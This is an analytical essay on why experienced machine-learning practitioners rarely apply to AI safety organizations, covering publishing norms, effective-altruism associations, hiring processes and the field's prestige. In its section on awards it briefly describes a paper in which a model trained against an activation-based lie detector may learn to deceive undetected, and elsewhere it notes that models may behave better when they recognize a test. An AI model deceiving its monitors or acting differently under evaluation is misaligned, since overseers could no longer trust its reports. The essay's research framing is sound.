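Defenders of the field's publishing habits first cite speed. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in machine learning is also working poorly, with overworked reviewers handing papers to chatbots. In a good forum discussion, readers can find a mistake within days.

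People who know each other also share information more freely and have less need to vet each other. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, found it much easier to deal with people he already knew than with strangers from the internet.

The community can also argue that it was right to start without the support of mainstream researchers, since waiting for it would have delayed the work by years. It worked on AI risk almost alone for close to a decade, when most academics thought the subject was silly.

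These were good reasons for a small group to work as it did in 2012, but they don't show that its habits help it recruit. Trust based on acquaintance makes it harder to hire strangers, and most veterans of mainstream machine learning are strangers to the group. Early concern is also less of an advantage now that many people outside the community share it. Speed is still a good reason to post a result quickly, but a weaker reason never to write the paper.

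### Two studies of a divided field

Two studies have measured how separated AI safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers, who work on problems such as bias, unfair decisions and accountability. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group.

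Roytburg and Miller also looked for the people who connect the two groups. For each pair of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, they found the shortest chain of co-authors linking them. The best-connected 1% of authors appeared in 58% of these chains. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, and has little to do with a quarrel between safety and ethics.

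The share of researcher pairs connected by a short chain is better evidence of a divide. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each group, compared with 21.5% when labels were assigned at random, a real but modest difference. About half of the researchers with two or more papers had some work on both subjects.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied how AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They then used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns.

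| How papers treat the other field | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement (little or no discussion) | 3,373 | 95.4% |
| Coexistence (both fields' concerns, side by side) | 72 | 2.0% |
| Bridging (joint work on a shared problem) | 59 | 1.7% |
| Confrontation (rejection of the other field's approach) | 32 | 0.9% |

Only 1.5% of ethics papers were confrontational, though that was over four times the share among safety papers. Open hostility is much rarer in research papers than one would expect from public arguments. "Disengagement" also sounds worse than it is, because most papers in any specialty don't discuss most other specialties. For example, there is no particular reason for a paper on making image classifiers robust to noise to discuss racial bias in lending.

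Neither study measures why experienced machine-learning practitioners don't apply for safety jobs. An engineer who improves recommendation systems belongs to neither group. Researchers who never write papers together may still be happy to work for each other's employers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that studying the communities themselves would take fieldwork by sociologists and anthropologists, which they didn't attempt. It would also help to know whether safety and ethics are further apart than other pairs of fields, such as computer vision and speech recognition.

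The studies do bear on the recruitment of AI ethics researchers, who know how to audit a model for harmful behavior. Much of that skill would be useful at METR or the AI Security Institute. Gleave, one of the 17 experts interviewed, thought people in AI ethics and AI safety wanted much the same things, including more testing and independent audits. If ethics researchers stay away because they associate safety with effective altruism, safety organizations are losing potential recruits who would need little retraining.

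Roytburg and Miller's data also count against cultural distance as a general explanation. They found 9,634 authors whose selected papers were purely about safety, about 16 times the estimated 600 people who worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025. Their definition of safety is broad, and many of these authors study robustness or security without catastrophe in mind. But thousands of people evidently work on related problems and publish at ordinary conferences without needing to join the community around LessWrong.

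### How well known and how disliked effective altruism is

Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of machine-learning practitioners about their views of effective altruism. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of American adults. In *Pulse 2024*, 12% said they had heard of the movement, but fewer than 1% passed a strict test of whether they had, and 2% passed a looser one. Rethink Priorities, which runs these surveys, found similar results among about 5,600 adults in early 2025.

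Of the respondents who passed the strict test in 2024, 51% had a positive opinion of effective altruism and 38% had a negative one. Of those who passed the looser test, 70% had a positive opinion and 22% had a negative one. People who understood the movement better were thus more likely to dislike it. But these percentages describe very few people. Nine respondents alluded to the collapse of FTX when explaining what effective altruism was. All nine had a negative opinion, and they made up more than half of everyone who did.

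Practitioners are almost certainly more likely than the average American to have heard of effective altruism. Awareness was higher among men, people aged 25 to 44, and those with more education or income, and machine-learning engineers tend to fit that description. Many also work in the same cities as effective altruists. If half of experienced practitioners know of the movement and 38% of those dislike it, then 19% of experienced practitioners dislike it. If none of that 19% applied and everyone else applied at the same rate, winning them all over would increase applications by about 23%. The same calculation gave 75% for people who think the risks of AI are overstated.

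The movement's critics also contradict each other. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a former Biden administration official says that people in Silicon Valley see effective altruists as close to the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Outside those circles, the usual reaction is "Who are you guys?", according to the founder of a program for people who make AI safety videos. An employer could offend fewer engineers by appearing less political, but not by moving towards either set of critics.

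### Dropping the label

*The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. It says they do this partly because they want to build organizations and political alliances too large for a niche ideology.

Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving is weaker evidence of the same trend, since the old name didn't mention effective altruism either. Most of the field's money still comes from the same source, and according to Transformer, the public's idea of AI safety is very hard to separate from the movement. A candidate who objects to effective altruism on principle will look up who funds a nonprofit, whatever its website says. Dropping the label is more likely to help with engineers who had only a vague bad impression of the movement.

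### Whether culture affects who applies

Practitioners encounter all three kinds of distance, but there is little evidence that any of the three stops people from applying. In the 2022 Stanford interviews, the researchers who didn't want to work on alignment mostly mentioned other priorities, skills or positions. Some may have disliked the community but been too polite to tell Gates. But many had never heard of AI alignment, so they are unlikely to have rejected the field because of its culture.

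Unfamiliar venues and language probably deter veterans more than newcomers. Students hear about AI safety from campus groups and have time to read forums, while senior engineers hear about jobs from former colleagues, few of whom work in AI safety. Veterans also have a reputation among mainstream researchers to protect, and they know enough earlier work to notice when someone reinvents it. Dislike of effective altruism is less clearly tied to age or experience.

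If culture were the main obstacle, employers furthest from the effective altruism and rationalist communities should find it easiest to hire experienced practitioners. The AI Security Institute fits this prediction, since it is part of the British government and attracts former staff of frontier companies. Its Alignment Project also drew applicants from far outside the usual safety groups. But the Institute offers early access to models and the project offered large grants, so neither case shows the effect of culture alone. Frontier companies fit the prediction less well, because they attract many experienced engineers even though Anthropic has close social ties to those communities.

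AI safety has become less foreign to machine-learning practitioners since 2022, as its researchers publish more papers and fewer of them use the name "effective altruism". Employers still report a shortage of senior staff, which is slight evidence against cultural distance as the reason so few apply. But over the same period, FTX's collapse made effective altruism more notorious and demand for staff grew, and either could also explain why the shortage continues.

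A nonprofit could test whether jargon or a link to effective altruism deters experienced practitioners by randomly showing visitors to its careers page one of three versions of the same job advert. One would describe the job in ordinary machine-learning terms, another would use AI safety jargon, and the third would use ordinary terms but add that donors linked to effective altruism fund the organization. If the jargon deterred experienced practitioners and the mention of donors didn't, the nonprofit would only need to rewrite its adverts. The test would miss people who never visit the page.

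Some suitable veterans probably don't learn about jobs they would consider because they don't know the field's language and venues (about 80% confidence). Dislike of effective altruism or of the community's social life very likely deters a few, especially ethics researchers. Most experienced practitioners seem to know too little about these communities to be avoiding them, so there is only about a 5% chance that cultural distance of any kind is the main reason they rarely apply.

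## How hiring and entry routes treat established professionals

Some experienced practitioners want to work in AI safety but give up because of what it takes to get in. Employers' entry routes suit recent graduates who can move to Berkeley for three months. If many experienced practitioners give up for this reason, employers could hire more of them by recruiting differently, without raising pay or persuading anyone that AI is dangerous.

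Hiring requirements can reduce the number of applications by putting people off, as when an engineer sees that a job requires a two-week trial and closes the page. Rejected candidates have already applied, so rejections can explain a lack of applicants only if word of them discourages other people.

### Fellowships

A common way to join an AI safety organization is to complete a fellowship, get a recommendation from the mentor who supervised it, and then do a work test and a paid trial. Redwood Research suggests that people looking for a fellowship apply to MATS or to Astra, which the Berkeley research center Constellation runs.

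The MATS program lasts 12 weeks, at 40 hours a week, usually in person in Berkeley or London. An engineer with a job has to resign or persuade an employer to grant three months' leave, and loses most of their income in the meantime. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists some exceptions. Very strong candidates with other responsibilities can sometimes work 20 hours a week, but not in the US on a J-1 exchange visa. MATS doesn't support visas for London. Remote work depends mainly on the mentor, and many mentors are open to it for people with family obligations. So an engineer in Bangalore who can only work part time because of young children would probably have to take part remotely, if a mentor agreed.

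Other fellowships have similar terms. Constellation rarely allows remote work, and Pivotal brings its fellows to London for nine weeks. Anthropic's program is more flexible and pays at least twice as much as MATS, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*.

| Fellowship | Approximate weekly stipend | Location |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | $1,600, plus housing | Berkeley or London, remote case by case |
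| Astra | $1,940 | Berkeley or London, rarely remote |
| Pivotal | £670, or £890 for senior fellows | London |
| Anthropic | $3,850 | Berkeley, London, or remote in the US, UK and Canada |

None of these programs guarantees a job afterwards. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 fellows now work in the field, but presumably few of them had senior jobs to give up.

A veteran engineer may not need a fellowship. In its *Research Engineer* advert, FAR.AI encourages applications from strong software engineers who are new to machine learning and from academics who have never worked in industry. For its *Research Lead* role, however, it asks for people who are "not a new entrant to AI safety". A professor with twenty years of papers on computer vision would probably have to join someone else's project first. This requirement is reasonable because the lead also directs millions of dollars in grants,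 but it rules out many of the people with the most experience of leading research.

### Recommendations, tests and trials

Experienced practitioners usually have plenty of former colleagues who would recommend them, but safety employers often don't know any of those colleagues. A 24-year-old who has just spent 12 weeks with a well-known safety researcher has a referee they do know. Having such a referee matters most for jobs that employers never advertise. One person who helps newcomers into the field guessed that these make up 30% to 50% of paid jobs, and another guessed over 80% of senior jobs and 20% of junior ones.

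Work tests take up applicants' free time. Epoch AI's *Our Hiring Process* describes a paid test of five to ten hours, which could take up to two weeks for a parent with five free hours a week. But Epoch AI grades the test anonymously, so it treats an outsider's answers the same as those of a manager's friend.

The paid trial is usually the hardest step for someone with a job. FAR.AI asked applicants for a senior research engineering post to complete a 72-minute programming test, a short screening call, two one-hour interviews and a trial of one to two weeks. The steps before the trial take about four hours in total, and the trial takes 40 to 80. An engineer with 15 days of annual leave would have to use five to ten of them for the trial. Some employment contracts also forbid paid work for anyone else, and American work visas often restrict their holders to one employer. FAR.AI says it may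 find another way to test people who can't do a trial.

FAR.AI's adverts from spring 2026 describe shorter trials, though this may be because the jobs are different. The process for research leads takes about 50 hours over four to six weeks. Other employers require even less time, according to METR and Apollo Research's *Careers at Apollo*.

| Employer | Work test | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, senior research engineer | 72 minutes | One to two weeks |
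| FAR.AI, research engineer | 72 minutes | Up to one week |
| FAR.AI, research lead | Portfolio review and 3.5 hours of talks and interviews | Five days |
| METR | One or more take-home tests | About two days, in person |
| Epoch AI | Five to ten hours | None listed |
| Apollo Research | 2 to 2.5 hours | None listed |

### What experienced career changers report

The most detailed complaints come from 25 interviews published in 2026. Eighteen were with experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety, and seven were with organization leaders and recruitment specialists. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting a family.

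One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including a work trial, several interviews with leaders and two tests that took eight hours in total. The applicant said that hiring for more senior jobs in another industry involved less. Another completed weeks of applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who didn't know their earlier work. Seven of the 18 came to feel they couldn't keep trying, and five started their own projects.

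Five of the seven people on the employers' side described questions meant to assess values that instead tested familiarity with the community, such as which events candidates had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary. Three organizations had trouble judging credentials from elsewhere, and nine candidates didn't know which achievements would count. One product specialist was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what to build.

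Employers do have a reason to ask about values. BlueDot found that they want people who can explain in their own words why work on AI risk matters. A candidate can do that without knowing what "p(doom)" means. One hiring manager at a small governance group said vocabulary didn't matter to them but taking the risk seriously did. An interviewer who judges concern by vocabulary will reject an engineer who is worried about AI risk but has never attended the field's conferences.

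Employers also have too many applications to read carefully. One organization received 670 for a single special-projects job, which would take 56 hours to read at five minutes each. One interviewee reported a pace of 30 seconds each, which would reduce the total to less than six hours but isn't long enough to understand an unfamiliar career. AI tools make this harder by producing CVs that match the advert perfectly. When one recruiter called applicants, some couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs. The applicants were not all weak, though, since one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance.

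These interviews probably exaggerate how badly the typical applicant fares. Most of the career changers volunteered after reading an earlier article about problems with hiring. The interviewers were trying to enter the field themselves, and they didn't separate people who had found a job from those still looking.

### What applies to machine-learning specialists

Most of the 18 career changers were not machine-learning specialists. They came from fields such as law, policy, consulting, communications, operations and technology, and many wanted jobs in management or operations. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the 670 applications about how many machine-learning engineers apply to FAR.AI.

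AI safety organizations probably have little difficulty judging the credentials of established machine-learning practitioners. A research manager may not know what a good public-health administrator does, but can read an engineer's code or a professor's NeurIPS papers. Knowledge of the community also seems to matter less for experimental research than for strategy or senior management. Lacking it could still count against a veteran who wants to lead a team, because some managers may prefer a less experienced insider to an older colleague who disagrees with them about which risks matter.

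Long hiring rounds and trials in another city affect engineers as much as lawyers. Engineers may even find them harder to accept, because technology companies want the same skills and may decide sooner. One interviewee said that large technology companies, at their best, make an offer to the first candidate who meets every requirement.

Older evidence suggests that technical hiring works well. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, written by someone at Apollo Research when the organization was new, describes most interview processes in the field as "meritocratic and high signal". Other organizations had rejected the author, who thought each had chosen the better candidate. The author may remember those rejections more kindly because they later got a job in the field. But they had both interviewed and been interviewed for technical roles, which makes this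 account more relevant to engineers than most of the 18.

The author also advised applicants to do some safety research and publish the code. This is sensible advice for a student with a free summer, but an engineer with children would have to do it at night, and an engineer whose employer owns everything they write might not be allowed to do it.

### Routes for people in mid-career

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that the field should approach established professionals instead of waiting for them to apply. Organizers would choose people by their record and invite them to a weekend workshop. Those who wanted to switch would get a grant to cover the transition, then help finding a co-founder or a job. The proposal assumes that a week of reading and a weekend workshop can teach a good professional enough about AI safety.

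The proposal is modeled on Praxis, whose organizers picked the most successful debaters of the past decade from competition results and invited them to two days of talks, with no application form. The organizers are now helping interested participants apply for jobs, but the proposal gives no figures on how many have found one. This method would suit machine learning well, because papers and public code make good people easy to identify. However, the proposal is mainly about managers and communications staff, and an invitation doesn't help an engineer who still faces a two-week trial.

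MATS has created a paid residency of six to 24 months that removes several of the obstacles. One of its three tracks, Bridge, is for experienced professionals, including those who can't uproot their lives for a fellowship, according to MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*. Residents earn $155,000 to $285,000 a year and get visa support. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* lists up to $25,000 for relocation, including costs for a partner and children. Professors on sabbatical may be able to join part-time. Engineers whose best work is confidential can ask their referees to vouch for it, according to MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates*.

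The residency still requires participants to spend at least a third of their time in a MATS office in London, Berkeley or Washington, which is almost nine weeks of a six-month stay. That is only about three weeks shorter than the ordinary fellowship, though a parent could presumably split it into shorter trips.

MATS says it wants Bridge participants to include machine-learning professors and senior industry researchers. Bridge will take up to 30 residents a year across all three tracks. MATS plans to make the first offers in late December 2026, so there are no results yet.

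### Commitment and the cost of a bad hire

Some people think employers should keep some of the difficulty in applying. A reader of the mid-career proposal replied that hardship might help select people who "really are committed", and that organizers who headhunt can't know beforehand who shares the field's aims. An engineer who gives up two weeks' leave for a work trial has shown more interest than one who sends the same CV to fifty companies.

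The same reader conceded, though, that family duties, like low pay, can stop someone however committed they are. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* raises a similar worry that the system may select people who can afford a long period of uncertainty. It mentions a career mentor who is leaving the field because they have family obligations and need an income.

A slow process can also lose the best candidates to other employers. If a fifth of the remaining strongest candidates accepted another job each month, about 73% would still be available after six weeks, but only 17% after eight months. Those left may be the most committed or the ones nobody else hired.

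The risk of a bad hire is a better reason for caution. FAR.AI's *Head of Engineering Research* advert describes a technical team of 15 that should double in 12 to 18 months. One bad hire in a team that size can take up much of a senior researcher's already scarce time. Leaving a job empty has drawbacks too, and an employer can estimate how long it is worth waiting to fill it.

In an example with invented numbers, a good hire produces one unit of value a month, while a bad hire loses two units a month for four months and then leaves the job empty. Over 24 months, hiring someone now with a 70% chance of being good is worth 14.4 units on average. Waiting for someone with a 90% chance is better only if that person can start within about seven months. For an employer who thinks AI is advancing so fast that only the next 12 months matter, that limit falls to a little over four months.

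A two-week trial that identified the better candidate immediately would be worth about 20 units. On these numbers, employers should keep their trials and shorten everything else, provided good candidates will agree to a trial. Trials can also help outsiders. One organization in the 2026 interviews found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. An employer that dropped its trials might rely even more on recommendations from friends.

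### How a reputation could reduce applications

An engineer who hears that a former colleague spent eight months on one application may never start one. Suppose the engineer would put in 100 hours of effort for a guaranteed safety job, and applying takes five hours. If they think they have a 10% chance of success, applying is worth ten hours of effort to them, so they apply. If the colleague's story lowers their estimate to 2%, applying is worth only two hours, so they don't. Believing that most jobs go to friends would have the same effect, even if this employer had advertised the job openly and would have hired them.

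The employer would see only that few experienced people had applied. It might not hear why, and might conclude that they weren't interested. One interviewee held back criticism of an organization because it also acted as a reference and was in close contact with other possible employers. A bad reputation could also outlast the practices that caused it, so an engineer might still expect a two-week trial from an employer that no longer uses one.

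But such a reputation can deter only people who have heard of it, and many experienced machine-learning practitioners know nothing about how AI safety organizations hire. It also didn't deter the 670 people who applied for the special-projects job.

Employers could measure part of the effect by recording how many people open the application form, finish it and withdraw at each later stage, broken down by years of machine-learning experience. If experienced applicants usually quit when they read about the trial, while newcomers continue, the trial is probably the reason. To learn about people who never open the form, employers could survey practitioners about how long they think hiring takes and how likely they think they are to be hired. Employers could also randomly vary whether the advert offers an alternative to the trial, as in the test for jargon, to see whether the alternative attracts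 more experienced practitioners.

### Whether the way in explains the shortage

Some hiring is slow, but the eight-month case is extreme. Apollo Research aims to have new staff start within three months of applying, and FAR.AI expects to choose a research lead in half that time. Veterans clearly give up more than newcomers to do fellowships and long trials. But many engineers can skip the fellowship, and advertised jobs favor experience. AIS Hiring Snapshot found far more openings with senior titles than for beginners.

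If trials kept experienced practitioners away, Apollo Research should attract more of them than FAR.AI does, but neither organization publishes figures that would show this. The AI Security Institute has up to six selection stages and still hires former staff of frontier AI companies, so the number of stages alone is unlikely to matter much. METR asks candidates for only about two days and still struggles to fill its jobs.

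MATS could provide the first evidence of the effect of easier entry by publishing how many professors and senior industry researchers apply for its residency, and comparing them with applicants to its fellowship. But the residency also pays much more and lasts longer than the fellowship, so a large response wouldn't show that easier entry was the reason.

Hiring practices very likely (about 85%) drive away some experienced practitioners who were ready to join the field. They are probably not the main reason so few apply (about a 5% chance), because most practitioners probably never get far enough to find out how long the work trial is.

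## The prestige of safety research before and after 2023

Some experienced machine-learning practitioners may not apply to AI safety organizations because taking a job there could damage their reputation among former colleagues who think of AI safety as science fiction. If this is right, experienced people should have become more willing to apply since 2023, when famous machine-learning researchers began to endorse the subject publicly.

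### Regard and what it buys

Prestige is the regard of one's peers. It helps people get publications, citations, promotion and the next job, but people can also have prestige without these rewards, or the reverse. A professor could publish twenty papers on a subject that colleagues privately find silly. A METR report that every frontier company reads might earn its authors great respect and still not help them get promoted at a university.

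Prestige matters most to professors because their peers review their papers and grant proposals and advise the university on whether to promote them. Tenure protects a professor's job, but a thesis on an unpopular subject makes it harder for their doctoral students to find work.

Industry researchers depend more on a manager, who knows what their work is worth to the company. Papers still help them change jobs, especially if they hope to return to a university. Many engineers never publish, and future employers judge them by their code, references and where they have worked. A hiring manager at a bank has heard of Google but probably not of METR, so an engineer may care more about how well known an employer is than about the prestige of the research field.

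### Before 2023

Krueger and Saphra recalled that most academics dismissed alignment research until recently. Few papers on it reached the main conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. It found nine safety papers among 2,701 in 2019, and 48 among 4,998 in 2022.

A subject with few papers can have trouble gaining more, because departments without a researcher in the field have no one to argue for hiring one, and conferences have few reviewers who can recognize good work. Stuart Russell founded a center for alignment research at Berkeley in 2016, but he had already co-written the standard textbook on AI, and a new assistant professor could not count on the same tolerance.

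Some of the low regard for safety research may have been deserved. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) found 34 safety papers at the main conferences in 2020, about six of them on agent foundations, the abstract theory of how an ideal agent would reason. Someone who built image classifiers could reasonably doubt that such theory had much to do with real systems.

### The statement on extinction risk

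On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to the New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). People who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning also signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not.

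The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concerns about AI's risks, and that it was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts shared them. Suppose 30 of a department's 100 researchers privately worry about AI, but each thinks only two or three others do. All 30 keep quiet to avoid looking foolish, and their silence makes the worry seem rarer than it is. A public list of names can correct that impression without changing anyone's opinion of the risk. At least four of the signatories were assistant professors, who usually still need their senior colleagues' support for promotion.

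However, someone can agree that a danger is serious without respecting the people who study it. A physicist, for example, can fear nuclear war and still think little of academic research on arms control. The executives' signatures may also have led some researchers to suspect hype.

Bengio has asked for "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about", and Hinton told Rolling Stone that digital intelligence replacing humans at the top was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Silva quotes Hinton's remark as an example of how the field neglects harm to Black people. The remark may therefore have lowered safety research's standing with some researchers, particularly in AI ethics, even though it raised it with others.

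Governments also endorsed safety research. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute later in 2023, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that similar institutes have spread to more countries. A government research post is probably easier to explain to a skeptical colleague than a job at a ten-person nonprofit in Berkeley.

### Counting safety papers

Safety is now an established subject at the main conferences, but how fast it has grown depends on what one counts.

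| Count | What it includes | Earlier share of papers | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Alignment, interpretability and misuse of advanced models, at three conferences | 0.3% (2019) | 8.3% (2026, before NeurIPS) |
| Silva | Much the same subjects, at ten conferences | 0.5% (2020) | 6.4% (2025) |
| Stanford HAI | Safety and security, plus bias, privacy and explainability, at four general conferences | About 8% (2019) | About 8% (2025) |

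In both narrow counts, the biggest change came between 2023 and 2024, when safety's share rose from 1.5% to about 4%. The broad count shows no growth in share, probably because papers on bias and privacy were already common in 2019. Even in that count, papers on security and safety nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, from 276 to 521.

*Still a drop in the bucket*, an even broader count by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, found about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or only 2% of all AI research.

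The definition also affects an earlier argument about cultural distance. The 9,634 safety authors that Roytburg and Miller found include people who work on robustness and explainability. When Silva reclassified 1,882 of their safety papers, only 27% met the narrower definition. If the same share of authors meets it, about 2,600 remain, which is still more than four times the field's estimated full-time technical staff.

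### Why more papers need not mean more respect

The number of accepted safety papers depends on how many researchers submit as well as on what reviewers think. Suppose researchers submit 200 safety papers one year and 2,000 a few years later, and reviewers accept a quarter each time. Acceptances rise from 50 to 500, although reviewers think no better of the subject. A fairer measure would compare the acceptance rate for safety papers with the rate for other papers. ICLR publishes the papers it rejects, so somebody could make this comparison for every year since 2019.

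Chatbots are another reason for the growth. After ChatGPT's release, millions of people used systems that anyone could try to trick into explaining how to make a bomb. By Silva's count, papers on attacking, defending or constraining models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Researchers can find these problems interesting without caring about human extinction or thinking more highly of people who do.

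A researcher who writes a good alignment paper today can expect a major conference to consider it seriously, which was much less certain in 2019. That may matter more to a professor deciding what a doctoral student should work on than whether colleagues admire the subject.

### Awards, posts and grants

Awards come closer to measuring regard, though there are few of them. ICML's judges honored seven of 53 candidates in 2026 (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, 2026). Both top awards went to work on diffusion models, which generate images or text by gradually removing noise.

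One of the five honorable mentions went to a safety paper co-written by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. It studies training a model against a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity. The model can become honest, or it can learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. The judges found some of the paper's language about deception "somewhat anthropomorphic" but considered the problem important. They read anonymized papers, so Gleave's reputation probably had little effect on their decision.

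Safety papers made up 8.3% of papers, so seven awards given at random would include 0.6 safety papers on average, and the actual count of one is about what we would expect. Award committees no longer seem to disfavor safety work, but a single award isn't enough to show that they favor it.

ICML also gives awards for position papers, which argue for a view. According to AIhub's *Congratulations to the ICML2025 award winners* (2025), one of the two 2025 winners argued that AI safety should prioritize the future of work. The 2026 winner argued that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. Both papers criticize the field's current direction, but they also treat the field as influential enough to be worth criticizing. In praising the 2026 winner, the ICML organizers called alignment methods technologies that "our community develops", which describes alignment as part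 of the community's own work rather than as "very fringe".

There is less evidence on academic posts. Saphra, who will soon become a professor at Boston University, told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic" and that academia was "not hurting for students". There seems to be no count of new faculty posts in AI safety, which would be more useful than one person's impression.

Universities now have more sources of money for safety research, including the Alignment Project and two American science agencies. Most published safety work doesn't seem to depend on Open Philanthropy, the field's main donor. In a count of about 2,300 papers from three conferences, 120 (5%) credited it, although the search may have missed some acknowledgments.

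### The subject, the companies and the nonprofits

AI safety can gain prestige as a subject without the organizations that specialize in it gaining any. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organization, program or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did, though the search missed roughly a tenth of the links.

These 804 papers are evidence that experienced researchers have taken up the subject. If each paper had one senior author, and the average senior author led two, about 400 senior researchers outside the established groups led safety work that two conferences accepted in 2026. Many of them probably wouldn't say they work on AI safety, and hardly any needed to apply to a safety organization to do this research.

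Company researchers probably have the highest standing. Google DeepMind's staff appear on 107 of the safety papers since 2019, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. ETO's *AI safety* puts Google's average at about 200 citations per article, compared with 90 for Carnegie Mellon University, the largest producer. Google's fame and computing power might bring its papers extra citations on any subject. But *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) also shows that safety and reliability account for a larger share of corporate papers on generative AI (20%) than of academic ones (14%).

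Nonprofits can also publish at these conferences. MATS led 48 of the papers, more than any other organization, and any professor would respect FAR.AI's honorable mention. However, many nonprofits specialize in kinds of safety research that the conferences rarely publish. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) make up 72% of the safety papers in Silva's count. Dangerous-capability tests, scheming, biological risk and control (limiting the damage a model could do even if it were hostile) make up only 1.3%, and METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research work mainly on these subjects.

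In the newer count, which covers three conferences and includes 2026, the same four subjects make up about 4% of papers, so their share may be growing. Neither count includes rejected or unsubmitted papers. METR's work may be rare at NeurIPS because METR prefers to publish reports.

### Reports that earn little academic credit

A professor who spends three years at a nonprofit writing reports and forum posts may return to the academic job market with a three-year gap in their publication record, while rivals will have kept publishing. The professor may have influenced how OpenAI tests its models, but a hiring committee unfamiliar with the field can't easily judge that influence.

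Writing a proper paper would solve the problem, but many safety researchers think they don't have time. Jacob Hilton told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel that "we can't be standing around writing". A 45-year-old professor who expects to need an academic job in 2035 will see this differently. People who expect AGI soon will tend to build organizations that suit those who share that expectation.

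Machine learning gives more credit for informal work than most sciences do, and Gleave thinks a researcher's influence now depends mostly on attention on Twitter. Safety articles also average more citations than AI research as a whole, at 28 per article compared with 16, according to ETO. But a few famous papers could account for that difference, since one article with 12,000 citations in every thousand would be enough. ETO's figures also cover published articles on a very broad range of subjects, so they don't show how a university would judge a METR report.

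The lack of academic credit hardly affects engineers, and it matters less to professors who can keep their posts and take a grant. Employers can also reduce the problem cheaply by giving research staff a month to turn their best report into a paper.

### Research norms that fit safety badly

More recognition from mainstream conferences might not be entirely good for safety research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that mainstream standards of evidence don't suit the subject. Most machine-learning papers show that a system can do something and report its average performance, but a safety claim has to show that a system won't do something, even in the worst case.

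Both differences make a safety claim much harder to support. One successful demonstration proves that a model can write a working virus. To show with 95% confidence that a model does so less than once in 1,000 requests, a researcher needs about 3,000 tests in which it never writes one. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests. These numbers hold only if the tests resemble real use and the model doesn't behave better when it recognizes a test.

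Safety research needs people who repeat each other's experiments, publish failures and look for flaws in reassuring results. Conferences mostly reward novelty, so someone who spends a year showing that a popular safety method doesn't work may get less credit than the person who invented it. As the field gains prestige, ambitious researchers may enter it and choose whatever is easiest to publish.

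Navaie tested part of this argument on ten alignment papers. None cited an independent check of its main claim, and only four reported worst-case results, though nine discussed their limitations. With so few papers, the true share of alignment papers with an independent check could be as high as 28%. Navaie coded all the papers alone. The pilot also had no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers, so it can't show whether alignment research is any better or worse.

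Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, including at least one hostile replication of every major safety claim and rewards for people who find flaws. A laboratory that adopted it alone would be at a disadvantage, because if its staff spent half their time checking results, it might publish half as many papers as its rivals. Conferences and funders would have to change what they reward, which is likely to take years.

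The mismatch could even help safety organizations recruit. Some experienced researchers are very good at finding flaws in other people's results but get little credit for it at a university. METR or the AI Security Institute could pay them to do it full time. Job adverts that made this offer explicitly might appeal to veterans who are tired of competing for small improvements on benchmarks.

### Whether applications rose with prestige

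Alignment research had low standing before 2023, and its standing has clearly improved since. It is harder to say whether the low standing deterred veterans more than newcomers. Senior researchers have a reputation to lose, and the professors Hobbhahn met in 2022 were more dismissive than the students. But a tenured professor can survive a few years of mockery, while a doctoral student who can't publish may have to leave research.

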